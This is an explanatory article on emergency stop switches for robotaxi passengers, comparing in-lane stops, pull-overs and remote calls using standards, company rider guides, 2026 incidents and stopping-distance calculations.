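# Emergency stop switches for passengers of driverless vehicles: when stopping helps and when it causes further collisions

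## What does a stop switch make a driverless vehicle do?

A passenger who sees danger ahead in a driverless taxi has no driver to warn and, in some vehicles, no brake pedal. The Cybercab, a two-seat car in Tesla's Robotaxi ride-hailing service, has neither steering wheel nor pedals, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). The passenger can instead use a stop switch, often a button on the ceiling or an icon on a touchscreen. The switch sends a stop request, which means any command from a person for the vehicle to stop moving. Depending on how it was designed, the vehicle may then brake at once in its lane, drive on to a place out of traffic, or keep going while a remote staff member answers a call.

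A stop switch can make the car brake immediately or look for a safer place to stop. Braking immediately may spare a person whom the sensors have missed, but with a lorry close behind in a fast lane, it may lead to a secondary collision (one caused by the stop itself). Looking for a safer place first reduces that risk, but the car then stops too late to help anyone ten metres ahead. Designers therefore have to decide how much of the stop the passenger should control and how much to leave to the machine, even where the law obliges an operator to accept stop requests.

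An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving. SAE International, an engineering body, grades these systems by level. At Level 3 a person must take over when prompted, while at Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to. Driverless taxis are Level 4. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop. The resulting stable, stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. "Minimal" means as low as the circumstances allow, which may not be very low, so even a car stopped in a live motorway lane can be in a minimal risk condition.

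### Four controls that are easy to confuse

A direct brake command acts on the brakes without going through the automated driving system (ADS). The brake pedal in an ordinary car works this way, and it lets the driver control when and how hard the car brakes, and so roughly where it stops. A button has no half-way position, so an engineer has to set the deceleration in advance. Someone or something must also keep steering while the vehicle slows.

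Companies mostly reserve controls that bypass or switch off the ADS for trained people. Motional (2021), which develops robotaxis based on the Hyundai Ioniq 5, described a "red button" in its driverless vehicles that serves as an emergency shutoff. In its plan for first responders in Nevada, Motional tells them to press a red button to disable autonomous mode and then turn the vehicle off. The button is not a brake and is presumably meant for a car that has already stopped. The Tesla Cybercab has a comparable control. Jalopnik reported in *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) that two riders filmed a hidden touchscreen panel with a virtual joystick and a stop button in September 2026. Neither rider could move the car with it, and first responders have to call Tesla and show a badge to get access. Some robotaxis have ordinary pedals, but these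 are not for passengers. Waymo asks riders whose trip has been interrupted not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal.

With an in-lane stop, the person chooses only when to stop. The ADS keeps the vehicle in its lane and sets the deceleration, without looking for a better place to stop, so the stopping place depends on the vehicle's speed and braking. Not a Tesla App described the controls during early access to Tesla's Robotaxi service in Model Y cars. Riders had "Pull Over" and "Support" on their screen, while the company's safety monitor in the front passenger seat had an additional control, "Stop in Lane". Teslarati reported that a monitor in Austin used it when the car had trouble with a UPS truck parallel parking in front of it. An in-lane stop can also happen without a request. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* tells riders that after a detected collision the vehicle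 should stop in its lane, switch on its hazard lights and open a call to support staff.

In a pull-over, the passenger decides only that the trip should end, and the ADS chooses where to stop, how to get there and how to brake. This is a sensible way to let out someone who feels sick, but it is nearly useless against a hazard straight ahead because the vehicle may have to drive past the hazard to reach the kerb.

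A call to a remote operator does not necessarily change the vehicle's movement. The operator, who is away from the vehicle but can talk to passengers and advise or command the vehicle, has to answer, understand the problem and decide whether to order a stop. Zoox's *Rider Manual* explains that staff who take an emergency call can address the problem themselves, request a pull-over or bring in first responders, and it warns that there may be a brief delay before the call connects. An operator's instruction may still pass through the ADS. Motional describes remote helpers who help the vehicle settle on a new path but do not take over the driving, so the ADS still controls the brakes.

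In a 2020 recommended practice, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, separated the stop function from the call function and compared them to the stop and call buttons in a lift, according to ANSI (2020). The comparison helps explain the two buttons but is less useful for understanding the stop itself, because a lift has no traffic behind it.

### How an automated driving system brings itself to a halt

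The international standard ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sorts minimal risk manoeuvres into types and gives detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest.

In a straight stop, or type 1, the ADS slows the vehicle without steering. This may be the only stop possible after a steering fault. It may be good enough on a straight road, but it is not on a bend. A car that brakes gently from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s2, travels about 48 m before it stops. If it goes straight while the road follows a curve of 300 m radius, it ends up almost 4 m to the side of its original path, which is about the width of a lane. If it brakes at 4 m/s2 instead, it stops in 24 m and drifts only about 1 m.

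In an in-lane stop, or type 2, the ADS controls both speed and steering, and the vehicle stops within the lane it was using. BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems* sets out the original proposal, which had three further types, ending in an adjacent lane, on the shoulder and in a parking lane. ISO's published framework groups the manoeuvres into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops, and allows the type to change during the manoeuvre. The ADS is supposed to select the type that best reduces the risk, given the vehicle's condition and the surrounding traffic. Waymo has told its riders that its cars make a similar choice, pulling over or, if it is safest, stopping in the road.

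ISO states that the aim of the manoeuvre is to stop in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible, and distinguishes it from sudden hard braking. It also accepts that the vehicle may break a traffic rule, for instance by stopping in a lane, if this keeps the risk down.

A passenger's press of the stop switch may not start a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO reserves the manoeuvre for an automated driving system (ADS) that cannot continue driving. Its examples are a failed component, a vehicle about to leave the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 3 user who does not take over when asked. A nervous passenger in a working car fits none of these. However, ISO's definition of the minimal risk condition also covers trips that "should not be continued", and a press of the switch is some evidence of that. ISO left the decision to begin the manoeuvre out of the standard because,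 it says, the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the triggers.

Once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun, the ADS may not return to normal driving by itself. But a rider who asks a Waymo car to pull over can cancel the request, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. That kind of pull-over therefore resembles a change of destination more than a fallback, although the two might look identical from the pavement.

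ISO also separates the manoeuvre from collision avoidance, which brakes for particular objects and runs independently and in parallel. A passenger who presses a stop switch because the vehicle has not detected a pedestrian wants the braking that collision avoidance should have supplied, and a manoeuvre designed to end the trip in an orderly way is a poor replacement. If an ADS fails so badly that it can no longer control the vehicle, the vehicle itself has a further backup, which ISO calls the failure mitigation strategy. A switch that only sends requests to the ADS would not work in that situation, which is a reason to give at least one switch another route to the brakes.

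### What factory machines can teach about the word "stop"

The emergency stop button comes from industry, where engineers distinguish between removing power and bringing a movement to a controlled end. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out the general principles and refers readers to another standard, IEC 60204-1, for the electrical details. *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1 and Stop Category 2?*, from the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric, gives the usual definitions of the stop categories. In category 0, the control system immediately removes power from the motors or other actuators. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop because nothing governs the movement after that. In category 1, the actuators keep their power until they have brought the machine to rest, then lose it. The trade magazine Control Design also describes category 2,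 a controlled stop after which the power stays on. For emergency stops, ISO 13850 provides for categories 0 and 1, and the choice depends on a risk assessment.

A category 0 stop would suit a car poorly because cutting power to the drive motor does not apply the brakes. If rolling and air resistance together slowed the car at 0.2 m/s², it would coast for nearly 500 m from 50 km/h. Moderate braking at 3 m/s² would stop it in 32 m. A broader power cut could also disable steering and sensing while the car was still moving. ISO notes in its machinery standard that equipment such as braking devices may need to keep running during an emergency stop. A road vehicle's switch should therefore work much like a category 1 stop, with the ADS keeping control until the wheels have stopped and the drive losing power only then. Hazard lights and the link to the remote operator should stay on after that.

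ISO calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards, because it protects no one until somebody has noticed the danger, found the button and pressed it. A guard over a saw blade protects even a worker who is looking the other way. A taxi passenger may be asleep or reading, so a stop switch cannot make up for an ADS that is bad at detecting pedestrians.

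Two other requirements in the machinery standard are harder to apply to driverless vehicles. The stop must not create additional hazards, and the person pressing the button must not have to consider the effects of doing so. This is usually feasible on a lathe, but the effects of stopping on a road depend on who is behind, how fast they are going and whether they are paying attention, and a passenger facing forwards knows little of this. One way to follow the principle is to let the ADS, which monitors the traffic behind, choose how to stop. This supports having the vehicle pull over, although doing so delays the stop. ISO wrote the standard for machinery, so it is a useful comparison but does not settle what taxis should do. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

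### What riders can press now

The companies' own instructions show which of these controls passengers get, though some instructions are more current than others. Tesla dated its Cybercab guide 4 September 2026. Motional's *Designing a Familiar and Intuitive Driverless Robotaxi Experience* (2021) gives the fullest account of the company's buttons, but it describes a design and may not match the cars now on the road. MOIA, the Volkswagen company testing automated shared vans, still has safety drivers on board.

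| Service | What a rider can use | What the company says happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen; "Support" | The car finds a safe spot unless the rider cancels; Support may call in | How long the search may take; how to get an immediate stop |
| Tesla, Robotaxi in general | "Pull Over" in the app or on the screen; "Support" | The car stops at the nearest safe location and a representative makes contact | What counts as a safe location |
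| Tesla, Cybercab | "Pull Over"; STOP button on the ceiling; full pull on the door lever | Icon and button both request a pull-over; the lever causes an in-lane stop, or possibly a pull-over at high speed | The speed at which the lever's effect changes; how hard the car brakes |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the screen; Emergency Call Button | Support confirms the request by audio, then the vehicle pulls over when it is safe; the call button reaches Support, not 911 | What happens to the request if Support does not answer |
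| Motional, 2021 design | Buttons for pulling over and for assistance; two ceiling buttons | The car pulls over safely; the ceiling buttons place a priority call | Whether an operator can order an immediate stop |
| MOIA, test phase | Support button; red SOS/Stop button | Each connects the rider with the fleet control centre | Whether the SOS/Stop button stops the vehicle |

None of these companies describes a direct brake command in its rider instructions, and none gives a deceleration or a maximum time for a pull-over. They usually offer a pull-over and a phone call. Only Tesla describes a way for a passenger to make the vehicle stop in its lane, and it does so for the Cybercab.

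The labels are little help in telling the controls apart, and a button marked "Stop" may not make the vehicle brake. MOIA has a button with that label but explains only that it opens a connection to the control centre, for example in a medical emergency. The car-news site Formacar reported that passengers in MOIA's van, the ID. Buzz AD, would be able to request an emergency stop, but MOIA does not confirm this on its help pages.

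The location of a control also affects how easily people can use it. Waymo's on-screen pull-over option is under the cabin preferences, which is fine for a rider who wants to get out early but slow for one who is frightened. Motional put physical buttons under each screen and gave them different shapes so that people with impaired vision could tell them apart. It also put a call button on the outside of the car for people who cannot get in.

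The Cybercab has the widest range of passenger controls, and its instructions are the hardest to follow. Tesla's overview of the cabin reserves the STOP button "for emergencies only", but its emergency section lists the same button, along with the touchscreen icon, as a way to end a ride when the situation is "not immediately dangerous". Pressing the button requests a pull-over and connects the rider to support staff. For imminent danger, or if the car does not respond to the request, Tesla tells riders to pull the mechanical door release firmly all the way up, which makes the car end the trip and stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. A light pull during the ride does not stop the car.

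The strongest stop available to a Cybercab passenger comes from opening a door while the car is moving. Elsewhere in the guide, Tesla writes that the door release lever is only for a loss of power. It also warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident and even death, so the passenger has to weigh the consequences of stopping, which the machinery standard is meant to prevent. At high speed, for example on a highway, the lever "might initiate a pull over instead of an immediate stop". Tesla does not say what counts as high speed, so a passenger who pulls the lever at 80 km/h cannot know in advance which the car will do.

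## In which emergencies can a passenger's stop request prevent harm?

A stop request is only worth making if people will be safer with the vehicle stopped than if it continues. This depends largely on how many seconds remain before the harm happens and on whether the passenger has information that the ADS lacks.

Every control takes time to work. A passenger needs perhaps two seconds to find and press a button, and an in-lane stop from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes nearly five more. A pull-over may take ten seconds on a quiet street or several minutes on a motorway without a shoulder. The delay on a call depends on how quickly the remote operator responds. When a child runs into the road, there is often too little time for any of these.

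Pressing the stop switch adds nothing if the ADS has already detected the hazard and is braking for it. Passengers can contribute most when they know something the sensors cannot detect, such as a pain in the chest or a smell of burning. They may also understand what the sensors detect better than the ADS does, for instance by recognising that the brown water ahead is a flood and not a puddle, though they can be wrong.

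The times in this table are rough estimates, and the last column is analysis, not the advice of any company.

| Emergency | Time before serious harm | What the passenger may know | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limb or strap caught in a door | A few seconds | Somebody is attached to the vehicle | In-lane stop |
| Fire in the cabin | Tens of seconds | Smell, heat, the first smoke | In-lane stop, unless a place out of traffic is seconds away |
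| Violence between passengers | Seconds to minutes | Threats, a weapon, who the victim is | Pull-over near other people, plus a call |
| Sudden illness | Usually minutes | Symptoms | Call |
| Floodwater ahead | Several seconds | The water is probably too deep | In-lane stop before the water |
| Smoke across the road | Several seconds | There is a fire, with people working at it | In-lane stop before the smoke |
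| Closed road | Seconds to tens of seconds | What the cones, signs and shouted orders mean | In-lane stop at the entrance; further in, it depends on the traffic |
| Vehicle repeating an error | Usually minutes | The same thing has just happened | Any stop that works, plus a call |

### Emergencies inside the cabin

An automated driving system (ADS) relies mainly on sensors that point outwards, so passengers are often the first to notice trouble inside the vehicle. *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), published by an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, lists a cabin fire and a threat of violence between passengers as reasons for an immediate stop. It also lists outside events such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge.

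Occupants have to escape a cabin fire, but they cannot safely get out until the vehicle has stopped. On a city street, stepping out into a traffic lane is probably less dangerous than breathing smoke for another half a minute while the vehicle looks for a kerb. A Waymo robotaxi caught fire after driving over fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, which does not mention whether anyone was inside.

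A strap caught in a door leaves even less time, but the vehicle is moving slowly. If the door closes on the strap of a bag whose owner is standing outside, the latch may shut normally over the thin fabric and a door sensor may detect nothing, but a passenger can see the strap and hear the shouting. A car that pulls away at 1.5 m/s² has gone about 7 m after three seconds and is doing 16 km/h. An in-lane stop at 3 m/s² takes another second and a half. Pulling over would be wrong because the car would drag the person while it looked for a space, much as a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

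Stopping the car does not treat a sudden illness. A passenger with a suspected heart attack needs an ambulance or a hospital, and stopping at the first free kerb may make both harder to reach. Calling for help is more useful, provided that the patient or a companion can still speak. If nobody can, remote staff have to rely on the cabin cameras, which provide little information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), Austin recorded 99 calls about unresponsive riders in Waymo's first nine months in the city. Most of the riders were asleep, and about 3% needed to go to hospital. A local ambulance commander said that dispatchers treat such a call as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant cannot tell whether the rider is breathing.

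One rider in Los Angeles stayed asleep in the car after a six-minute trip until firefighters opened the door nearly an hour later. He was fine, but if he had been having a stroke, treatment would have been delayed by that long even though the car had stopped properly at the end of its trip. A conscious passenger can press the call button and tell the operator about symptoms that the camera cannot show.

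If one passenger attacks another, stopping the vehicle lets the victim get out, but the attacker can get out too, perhaps on an empty road at night. The attacker can also press the button. Pulling over near other people, with an operator on the line, therefore seems better than stopping immediately, unless the victim's only chance is to get out at once. If attackers outside stand in front of the vehicle, the passengers want it to move.

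The operator may also learn of a danger in the cabin without a passenger's request. Shortly before 4 a.m. on 3 September 2026, Waymo pulled over a car in San Francisco after detecting what it called a breach of its terms of service involving a firearm, and alerted the emergency services. Police detained two juveniles and found a loaded assault-style rifle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Waymo did not explain how it had detected the weapon. In-cabin monitoring could help a victim who is afraid to reach for a button, but passengers cannot rely on it.

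### Hazards that a passenger could see through the windscreen

In several robotaxi failures in 2026, a person looking ahead would probably have recognised the hazard. The effect of a different control has to be inferred, because neither the companies' recall filings nor the riders' accounts establish it.

The first recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It ended up in "an active waterway", according to a Waymo statement in Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Waymo recalled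 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

The sensors had detected the water, so a passenger would have been correcting the car's bad judgement. Stopping in the lane before the flood would probably have saved the car. From 64 km/h, pressing a button and then braking at 3 m/s² takes almost 90 m, and it would be hard for a passenger to see the water from that far away through rain at night. But the car had already slowed down, and from 30 km/h the same sequence takes less than 30 m. A call to an operator would have come too late unless the operator was already watching.

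A pull-over is harder to recommend, because the system that has just misjudged the water chooses where to stop. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that a Waymo car carrying one of its videographers, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times during a flash flood in Atlanta that May. The car first got stuck in a flooded church car park while pulling over for safety. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, and stood there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. It then got stuck under a bridge, where it had taken the lane with the deeper water.

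Knudsen's 20-minute journey took two and a half hours. She said that a customer service agent reversed the car out of the water on the first and third occasions. Waymo replied that its staff can only suggest manoeuvres, not drive the cars remotely. Either way, human help got her out twice. Stopping in its lane might have helped in the few seconds before the car entered each flood, but once the wheels were in the water, it would only have kept her there.

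The smoke recall also began with an empty vehicle. On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene not yet marked off with cones. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Zoox wrote in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), that the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped. A remote employee then guided it back out in reverse, and firefighters coned off two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries or similar events, and updated the software on all 105 vehicles.

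If a passenger had been on board, requesting an in-lane stop before the vehicle reached the smoke would probably have helped, because a person can guess that thick smoke across a street means a fire and people fighting it. A request a few seconds later would have been useless because the vehicle was already stopping, and in a bad place. Pulling over might have put it beside the fire engines. The remote employee's guidance helped only to get the vehicle out again.

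In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when their Waymo car tried to merge near freeway roadworks, drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and Slade recalled shouts of "Stop Waymo", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). In CBS News's *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo as it sped through construction*, he said the car accelerated for roughly 20 seconds and reached 70 mph (113 km/h) in the closed lane. "No one was picking up," he said. A Waymo representative spoke to the couple only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over in a residential street.

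It is unclear from Slade's account whether the couple tried the pull-over button. It would probably have made little difference, since the car did eventually pull over and the danger came before that. The call failed because nobody answered in time. An in-lane stop from 70 mph at 3 m/s² takes about 12 seconds, including the time to press the switch, so a quick request might have stopped the car before it reached anyone working on the road. Stopping in the lane would also have been risky, with a patrol car behind and perhaps works lorries too. But the cones should have kept most traffic out of that lane, so stopping there is more defensible than stopping in the next lane.

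Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May alone, the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo said its automated driving system had failed to recognise the roadworks, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software to slow the car when it may be in a construction zone, and gave its remote staff more scope to help. The update was finished in June, but someone still needed to notice closures that the software missed. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another closure on the same highway, and the next day one tried to pass patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November.

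A vehicle that keeps making the same mistake at low speed ought to be the easiest emergency to deal with, because there is usually plenty of time. Mike Johns became known for a video of his Waymo ride, in or before 2025, during which the car kept circling a car park. According to Smiley's *Going in circles*, the stop buttons in the car and the app seemingly did not work, and he had to get help from Waymo's support staff. This second-hand account is weak evidence about what went wrong with the buttons. They may have failed, or the car may have accepted the request but been unable to find a way to carry it out.

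These faults would need different remedies. Smiley argues for a stop button that works without an internet connection, which would deal with a lost signal. The button would not help if its request went to the same route planner that was sending the car round in circles. An in-lane stop probably would help, because it needs no route. At 15 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 3 m. The call did work for Johns, and it was adequate because waiting did him no physical harm.

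### Where the vehicle should keep moving

A stopped vehicle can't run into anything, but whatever is coming towards it can still hit it. A car stopped on a railway line, for example, is in great danger. In the following places, the occupants will usually be safer if the vehicle keeps going a little longer, even if they have asked it to stop.

**Level crossings.** On 16 November 2026 a Waymo car backed through the gates of a trolley crossing in San Diego, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* describes video of the car stopped across the tracks as the warning lights flashed and reversing as a train approached. A station guard said two passengers had got out when they saw the gates coming down, according to *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*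 on the Bosnian news site Mondo. The empty car then broke a gate and its own rear window. Nobody was hurt.

The passengers were right to leave, and the car was right to move, even though this damaged a gate. The only bad choice would have been to stop again. If a passenger asks to stop while the car is still crossing, the car should also clear the tracks first. This takes little time, since a car at 30 km/h covers 15 m of crossing in under two seconds. A car that has already stopped on the tracks can move 10 m in less than four seconds if it accelerates at 1.5 m/s².

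The car need not always go over the crossing, though. On 7 March 2026 an empty Waymo in Texas stopped beyond the barrier arm but short of the rails. Waymo said that the lights had only just begun to flash and that braking hard enough to stop before the arm risked a collision from behind, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. Waymo also said the car was more than 2.5 m from the tracks. That was enough, but a passenger watching the train go by might not have thought so. A stop button would not have helped at that point because the car had already stopped.

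If a vehicle catches fire in a tunnel, driving out may be safer than stopping, because smoke can collect around people who get out and they may have a long way to walk. With 1 km left to the exit, driving out at 60 km/h takes a minute, while walking takes about 14 minutes unless there is an emergency exit on the way. This reasoning doesn't apply if the road ahead is blocked, the vehicle is losing power or the cabin is already full of smoke. If the fire is in another vehicle further ahead, the occupants need to stop well short of it and leave on foot, away from the smoke.

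During a wildfire, a car that stops on an evacuation road exposes its occupants to heat and smoke and blocks the people behind. A passenger who sees flames ahead may be right that the car should not continue, but it needs to turn round, which neither an in-lane stop nor a pull-over achieves. A remote operator might be able to reroute the car if the phone network still works and the operator is not busy with many other cars.

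The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium warned against stopping unnecessarily in the middle of high-speed traffic. This applies even in some real emergencies. If the cabin fills with smoke while the car is in the middle lane of a motorway, stopping there forces the occupants to either stay in the smoke or get out into traffic. Driving ten more seconds to reach the shoulder is usually safer, but driving ten more minutes to the next exit is not.

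Floodwater is another such place once the vehicle is in it, though the way out is often backwards. In all of these places the vehicle may need to move again soon after a stop, which conflicts with any rule that holds it still. The consortium suggested that after an emergency stop a vehicle could stay where it is until, for example, the fleet operator authorises it to go on. On 7 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix with a train approaching, its passenger got out, and the car then continued along the tracks near another train, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). A hold would have prevented the car from continuing along the tracks, but in San Diego it would have kept the car in front of the trolley unless somebody had answered within seconds.

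## Could a passenger stop the vehicle in time for a child who runs into the road?

A passenger usually could not stop the vehicle in time. At town speeds, a car travels farther while the passenger reaches for the switch than while braking, so it reaches a child who steps out close ahead before pressing the switch has any effect. The passenger has a better chance if the car is moving very slowly or the child is visible from far away. Even then, pressing the switch helps only if the automated driving system (ADS) has missed the child.

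### How far the car travels before it stops

The vehicle keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes. The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where d is the distance in metres, v the speed in m/s, t the reaction time in seconds and a the deceleration in m/s². The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take a moment longer, which adds a little to every distance below.

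Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) when a child steps out 15 m ahead. If the ADS reacts in 0.3 s, the car travels 3.3 m before it brakes. At 7 m/s², braking takes another 8.8 m, so the car stops after about 12 m, almost 3 m short of the child. If a passenger needs 2 s to see the child, decide, reach the button and press it, the car travels 22 m before braking begins.

At a steady 40 km/h, the car reaches the child in 1.35 s. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, calls this interval the time to collision. For someone crossing the road, it is the distance to that person's line of movement divided by the vehicle's speed. If the time to collision is shorter than the passenger's reaction time, stronger brakes make no difference. In this example, an ADS that works properly has also stopped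 the car after 1.9 s, before the passenger presses the button.

The Commission also distinguishes driving functions that take milliseconds, such as braking for an emerging hazard, from those that take seconds, such as choosing a lane or overtaking. A person also takes seconds to press a button.

### What if the reaction times are different?

Both reaction times are assumptions. An ADS may need longer than 0.3 s if its sensors detect only part of the child. A passenger who is watching the road with a hand near the button may need less than 2 s, and one who is reading may never press it. At 40 km/h, every extra tenth of a second adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance.

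| Reaction time | Travelled before braking | Stopping distance at 7 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 3 m | 12 m | 19 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m | 14 m | 21 m |
| 1 s | 11 m | 20 m | 27 m |
| 1.5 s | 17 m | 25 m | 32 m |
| 2 s | 22 m | 31 m | 38 m |
| 3 s | 33 m | 42 m | 49 m |

To stop within 15 m at 7 m/s², the vehicle must start braking within 0.56 s. That barely gives a passenger time to notice the child, let alone reach a button on the ceiling. The ADS has little time to spare either. If it took 0.6 s to react, it would narrowly fail to stop in time, and if it reacted in 0.3 s but braked at only 4 m/s², it would hit the child at about 20 km/h.

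Speed affects the result more than any plausible improvement in the passenger's reactions. At 20 km/h, a passenger who takes 2 s to react can stop the car in about 13 m with braking at 7 m/s², before it reaches a child 15 m ahead. A stop switch could therefore save a child in a car park or a crowded side street if it triggers hard braking immediately.

### If the ADS does not react at all

At 40 km/h, a passenger who takes 2 s to react can prevent the collision if the switch brakes the car at 7 m/s² and the child is visible from more than about 31 m away. This distance increases to about 38 m if the switch brakes at 4 m/s², and to 43 m for the in-lane stop at 3 m/s² used in earlier examples.

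Pressing the switch can also make a collision less severe, but only over a narrow range of distances. If the child is 22 m away or closer when the passenger first sees them, the press comes too late to slow the car at all. At 25 m, braking at 7 m/s² reduces the impact speed only from 40 to 33 km/h. At 28 m the car hits the child at about 23 km/h, and at 30 m at about 14 km/h. The speed drops most in the last few metres because braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount for every metre travelled.

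At these distances, a passenger could not stop the car in time for most children who run out from behind a parked car. A car at 40 km/h takes 2.8 s to cover 31 m, and a child running at 3 m/s covers more than 8 m in that time, which is over twice the width of a traffic lane. A child who is in the car's path when it arrives must have run several metres in plain view, perhaps from the far pavement, or have stopped or fallen in the road. A passenger may well be able to stop the car in time for a child who has paused to pick up a ball.

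The passenger also has to decide before it is clear that the ADS has failed. An ADS that brakes hard can wait until the child is 12 m away, so a car that has not slowed down at 31 m may be working properly. An ADS that normally brakes gently, at 2 m/s², should begin to respond about 34 m from the child. A passenger who notices that it has not done so has roughly 3 m, or 0.3 s, before even a hard stop comes too late. The passengers who prevent a collision will mostly be those who press early, but many early presses will be unnecessary because the ADS was about to brake anyway.

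If the ADS has failed to detect the child but otherwise works, it can still stop in its lane when a passenger presses the switch, because this does not require recognising what is in the road. If the ADS has frozen, the switch must operate the brakes without it. Waymo and Zoox both have backup braking systems, and Zoox's robotaxi has an independent emergency brake, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Neither company's rider instructions mention a switch that operates these systems.

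### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty, so nobody inside could have pressed a stop switch. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. The car then turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, a Chevrolet Suburban.

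The NTSB puts the car's speed at 17 mph (27 km/h). The car braked, hit the girl near its front-right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

The official accounts differ on what hid the girl from view. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), by the regulator NHTSA, describes a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

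Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the ADS detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. It estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), using a model of a human driver that it calls peer-reviewed but does not name. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph figure but has not published an impact speed.

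Waymo's three speeds allow a rough reconstruction. If the car braked at 7 m/s², it slowed from 17 to 6 mph in 3.6 m and 0.7 s. A driver who braked equally hard from 17 mph and hit the girl at 14 mph would have started braking only 1.3 m before the impact, about 0.3 s later than the ADS. That delay is enough to explain the whole difference between the two impact speeds.

The model driver has a brake pedal within reach, while a passenger has to find a switch. At 17 mph, the car would have travelled 15 m before braking if a passenger needed 2 s to press the switch. If the ADS took 0.3 s to react, the girl was about 6 m ahead when she came into view, and the car reached her one second later, before that passenger could have pressed the switch.

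Waymo's comparison is about who brakes sooner once a child has appeared. It presumably gives the human driver the same 17 mph, but a careful person might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 253 (289 minus 36). The square of 15 is only 225, so a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had begun braking at the same point and equally hard, whatever the deceleration was. On the same assumptions, even the slower-reacting human driver would have stopped in time from about 13 mph.

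The collision happened in a 25 mph (40 km/h) zone, only about 40 feet (12 m) after the car had left a 15 mph zone. By the same reconstruction, a car travelling at 25 mph would have hit the girl at about 21 mph (34 km/h). The car's low speed may therefore have spared her serious injury, although a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision.

The local news site Santa Monica Next suggested in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably been above the limit moments before. That is possible, but the published distances do not prove it. If the car braked at 7 m/s², it began braking about 8.6 m after leaving the 15 mph zone. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating at only 0.75 m/s², which is gentle for a car that has just pulled away from a stop sign.

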